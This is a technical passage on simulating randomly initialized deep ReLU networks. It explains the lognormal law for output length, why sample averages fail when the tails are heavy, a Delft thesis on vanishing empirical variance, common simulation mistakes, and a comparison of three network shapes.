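At depth 50, the sample mean and variance of the logarithms should match the exact values given earlier, $-1.27$ and 2.60, with standard errors of about 0.016 and 0.04. A correct program will therefore usually give a variance noticeably above the predicted 2.5. One can tell this approximation error from a bug by widening the network with $L/n$ fixed. When Li and colleagues did this for residual networks as deep as they were wide, the error in the variance shrank like $1/n$. For a plain network with $L=n$, the error should be about $18.5/n$.

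The last line prints the largest gap between the cumulative distribution function of the simulated outputs and that of each candidate. This gap should be about 0.13 for the Gaussian. For the mixture it should be about 0.01, which is within sampling error.

Each network should contribute only one output to the sample. Once the hidden layers are fixed, the outputs of a single network are independent Gaussians, so 10,000 outputs from one network would look Gaussian at any depth.

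### Sampling the layer factors directly

The program draws 5 billion weights to produce 10,000 numbers per depth. The product identity allows a much cheaper method: draw each layer's number of active units, then the chi-squared variable that goes with it, and add up the logarithms of the resulting layer factors. In code:

```python
L = 50
K = rng.binomial(n, 0.5, (N, L))
F = 4 / n * rng.standard_gamma(K / 2)    # zero when K is zero
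logV = np.log(F).sum(axis=1)
```

This method draws two random numbers per layer instead of 10,000, so it can easily simulate a million networks. Burkholz and Dubatovka (2018), in *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry*, derive a one-layer distribution that also covers random biases. With weight variance $C_W/n$ and bias variance $C_b$, a squared length $y$ becomes $(C_Wy/n+C_b)\,\chi^2(K)$ at the next layer. They also point out that updating the distribution numerically on a grid, layer by layer, avoids sampling error.

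The shortcut assumes the product identity, so it tests only the lognormal approximation and can't reveal a mistake in the network code. Simulating a few thousand whole networks is enough to check the code, and the shortcut can then generate the large samples.

A network of width 1 also provides an exact test case. In *Vanishing Curvature and the Power of Adaptive Methods* (2021), Orvieto, Kohler and colleagues consider a linear network with one unit per layer and weights uniform between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$. For an input of 1, $L\log\sqrt3$ minus the logarithm of the absolute output is a sum of $L$ independent exponential variables with mean 1. After 20 layers, the median absolute output is about 0.00017, although the mean squared output is still 1.

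### Why the sample mean fails

The mean squared length is exactly 1 at every depth, which makes it a tempting thing to check. But an average over $N$ networks has a relative standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1+5/n)^L-1}{N}}.$$

For $n=100$ and $N=10{,}000$, this is about 3% at depth 50 and 130% at depth 200.

The sample average usually comes out too low and occasionally far too high. It can't fall 130% short, because the numbers being averaged are positive. In the lognormal approximation, the 1 in 10,000 networks with the largest values supply 29% of the mean at depth 200 and 77% at depth 400. The error bar calculated from the same sample does little to reveal this problem, because it depends on the average of the squares, and at depth 200 half of that average comes from about one network in 8 billion.

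The same thing happens in geometric Brownian motion, a model of random multiplicative growth. *The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion* (2018) follows the average of 256 simulated paths. The average stays near the expected value at first, but later the largest path dominates it. According to *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion* (2012), the time before an average of $N$ paths departs from the expected value grows only like $\log N$.

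For networks, depth plays the role of time. At width 100, networks rarer than one in 10,000 account for half of the mean at depth 277, and networks rarer than one in a million account for half at depth 452. So simulating a hundred times as many networks extends the reachable depth by only about 60%.

Sample kurtosis becomes unreliable at a smaller depth than the mean squared length does. At width 100 and depth 50, the mean squared length is still accurate to 3%, but the average fourth power of the output has a relative standard error of about 340%. Averaging $3V^2$ instead, where $V$ is the squared length, removes the noise from the output weights, but the error is still 100%.

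For a plain network, we can avoid this problem by averaging each layer's factor over the $N$ draws and then multiplying the $L$ averages. Since the factors are independent, the product still estimates the mean squared length, and its relative standard error is only about $\sqrt{\beta/N}$, or 3% at depth 200. Doing the same with the squared factors estimates the kurtosis at depth 50 to about 3%. This method doesn't work for an ordinary ResNet, because its factors are correlated.

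Otherwise it is better to check logarithms and medians. Orvieto and colleagues used the median for this reason. They showed that a width proportional to the depth keeps the median squared length away from zero, because a mean and a median never differ by more than one standard deviation. For a linear network with 50 layers, a width of 448 guarantees a median above 0.5 by this argument. This width is cautious, since the lognormal approximation predicts that about 72 is enough.

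### The Delft study of vanishing empirical variance

Grzejdziak's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Vanishing Empirical Variance in Randomly Initialized Networks* (2023), treats the failure of the sample average as a property of deep networks in its own right. Its core is a paper with Marco Loog and David Tax that was under review at NeurIPS when the thesis appeared.

The main theorem is that the kurtosis of each output grows without limit as depth increases, for He-initialized networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU units and widths between 2 and some fixed maximum. The proof tracks two quantities from layer to layer, the kurtosis and the covariance between the squares of two units, and shows that the matrix linking one layer to the next has an eigenvalue above 1. For ReLU with Gaussian weights, the recursion reduces to multiplying the kurtosis by $1+5/n$ at each layer.

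Grzejdziak then argues that the variance of a finite sample of outputs must tend to zero, even though the true variance stays constant. The argument approximates the sample variance by a scaled chi-squared variable with the same mean and variance. The degrees of freedom of this variable fall to zero as the kurtosis grows.

But a large kurtosis doesn't by itself make the sample variance vanish. For example, a variable could be a standard Gaussian with probability $1-p$ and equal $\pm p^{-3/8}$ with probability $p$. As $p$ shrinks, the kurtosis grows like $p^{-1/2}$, but a sample of fixed size almost always looks like an ordinary Gaussian sample. The sample variance does vanish for ReLU networks of bounded width, because the drift of the logarithm pushes each output towards zero.

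In the main experiment, Grzejdziak drew 10,000 networks of width 10 and depth 100 for most of the initialization methods, passed the whole CIFAR-10 training set through each one, and measured the variance of its outputs across the images. After 80 layers, this variance was below 0.001 in at least 90% of the networks for He initialization and three other random methods, but it exploded for a fifth method, MetaInit.

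The layer factors alone would put 90% of the He-initialized networks below about $10^{-6}$ at that depth, so the result agrees with the theory. But it isn't a clean test of the sampling argument, which assumes independent draws, because the images all passed through the same network.

Grzejdziak also trained networks for 500 steps with the Adam optimizer. The random methods failed at the largest depths, and the thesis concludes that they can't train arbitrarily deep networks. But 500 steps at a low learning rate are too few to establish that. Orvieto and colleagues successfully trained a He-initialized network with 128 layers of width 32, using RMSprop, an optimizer that adapts each weight's step to the size of its recent gradients. That network has $\beta=20$, while the deepest width-200 network in the thesis has $\beta=12.5$. Plain stochastic gradient descent struggled on the same 128-layer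 network.

The thesis also argues that skip connections can't stop the kurtosis from growing, but they do if the branches shrink suitably with depth.

### Randomness over weights and over inputs

The formulas in this procedure describe one fixed input and many random networks. Fixing the network and varying the input is a different experiment. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study that experiment in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* and stress that most of the theory of wide random networks concerns a fixed input and random networks.

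Measuring the variance across inputs to one network, instead of across random networks, usually gives a log-variance far below $\beta$. Depth makes the signals of equal-length inputs nearly identical, so their log-lengths differ little within one network. Inputs of different lengths add a spread unrelated to depth.

Variance across inputs can also vanish for a reason unrelated to layer factors. *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that this variance tends to zero with depth even at infinite width, where every layer factor is 1. In that paper's simulations, the decay was slower in narrower networks. This may be the averaging problem again, because for a small angle $\theta$ between two inputs, the average of $\sin^2\theta$ falls more slowly at finite width than at infinite width, while its typical value falls faster.

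The phrase "empirical variance" does not identify which experiment someone ran. In Grzejdziak's thesis it means the variance across images, which is tiny in most networks. Hanin uses it for the variance across squared derivatives within one network, and the average of that variance over networks grows exponentially. Labatie avoids the confusion by averaging over the dataset, which leaves only the weights random.

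### Other mistakes and how they show up

- **Testing one unit instead of the layer.** Hanin and Nica's theorem is about the length of a whole layer. The logarithm of a single squared output has a mean that is lower by 1.27 and a variance that is higher by 4.93. At width 100 and depth 50, the variance comes out near 7.5 instead of 2.6.
- **Measuring before the ReLU.** The mean of the logarithm is too high by about $\log2\approx0.69$, and the last layer adds $2/n$ to the variance instead of $5/n$.
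- **Getting the input scale wrong.** The variance is right but the mean is off by a constant. With 784 inputs, width 100 and first-layer weights of variance $2/784$, the constant is $\log(100/784)\approx-2.06$.
- **Counting layers differently.** One extra ReLU layer adds $5/n$ to $\beta$, and the linear input layer in Li and colleagues' network adds $2/n$. The discrepancy stays the same at every depth, so plotting the variance against $L$ gives the right slope and the wrong intercept.
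- **Numerical underflow.** There are far more zeros than $1-(1-2^{-n})^L$ predicts. At width 10, a typical squared length drops below the normal range of single precision after about 285 layers. Rescaling the signal at every layer, as the program does, prevents this.
- **Trusting a Gaussian-looking centre.** At $\beta=0.05$, the Gaussian and the mixture differ by at most 0.0035 in cumulative probability, so it takes over 150,000 draws to bring the sampling error down to the size of the gap. Yet outputs beyond six standard deviations are about 80 times as common under the mixture.

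A histogram isn't enough to check the last point. Wu and colleagues note that with $N$ samples, plain counting is worse than guessing zero for any event with probability below $1/N$. For a single output, it is better to average the exact Gaussian tail probabilities given each simulated $V$, but this also needs enough of the rare networks with large $V$.

### Three architectures

The table shows the results of the procedure for three plain ReLU networks, with 10,000 draws of each. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is predicted from $\beta$ and the second is calculated from the exact layer factors. The simulation should reproduce the second number.

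| | Wide and shallow | As deep as wide | Narrow and very deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width and depth | $n=1{,}000$, $L=10$ | $n=100$, $L=100$ | $n=10$, $L=100$ |
| $\beta$ | 0.05 | 5 | 50 |
| Expected zeros | 0 | 0 | about 930 |
| Mean of the logarithm | $-0.025$; $-0.025$ | $-2.5$; $-2.54$ | $-25$; $-30.7$ |
| Variance of the logarithm | 0.05; 0.050 | 5; 5.2 | 50; 87 |
| Relative standard error of the mean squared length | 0.2% | 11% | 6.4 million times the mean |
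| Largest gap between the output's distribution function and the Gaussian | 0.0035 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| What to use | Gaussian for ordinary values, mixture for the tails | Mixture | Exact layer factors |

The true mean squared length in the narrow network is 1, but the average of 10,000 draws will typically be below 0.01. Fitting a lognormal to the surviving networks gives a mean of about 300,000. Multiplying the layer-by-layer averages from the shortcut recovers the true mean to within about 7%.
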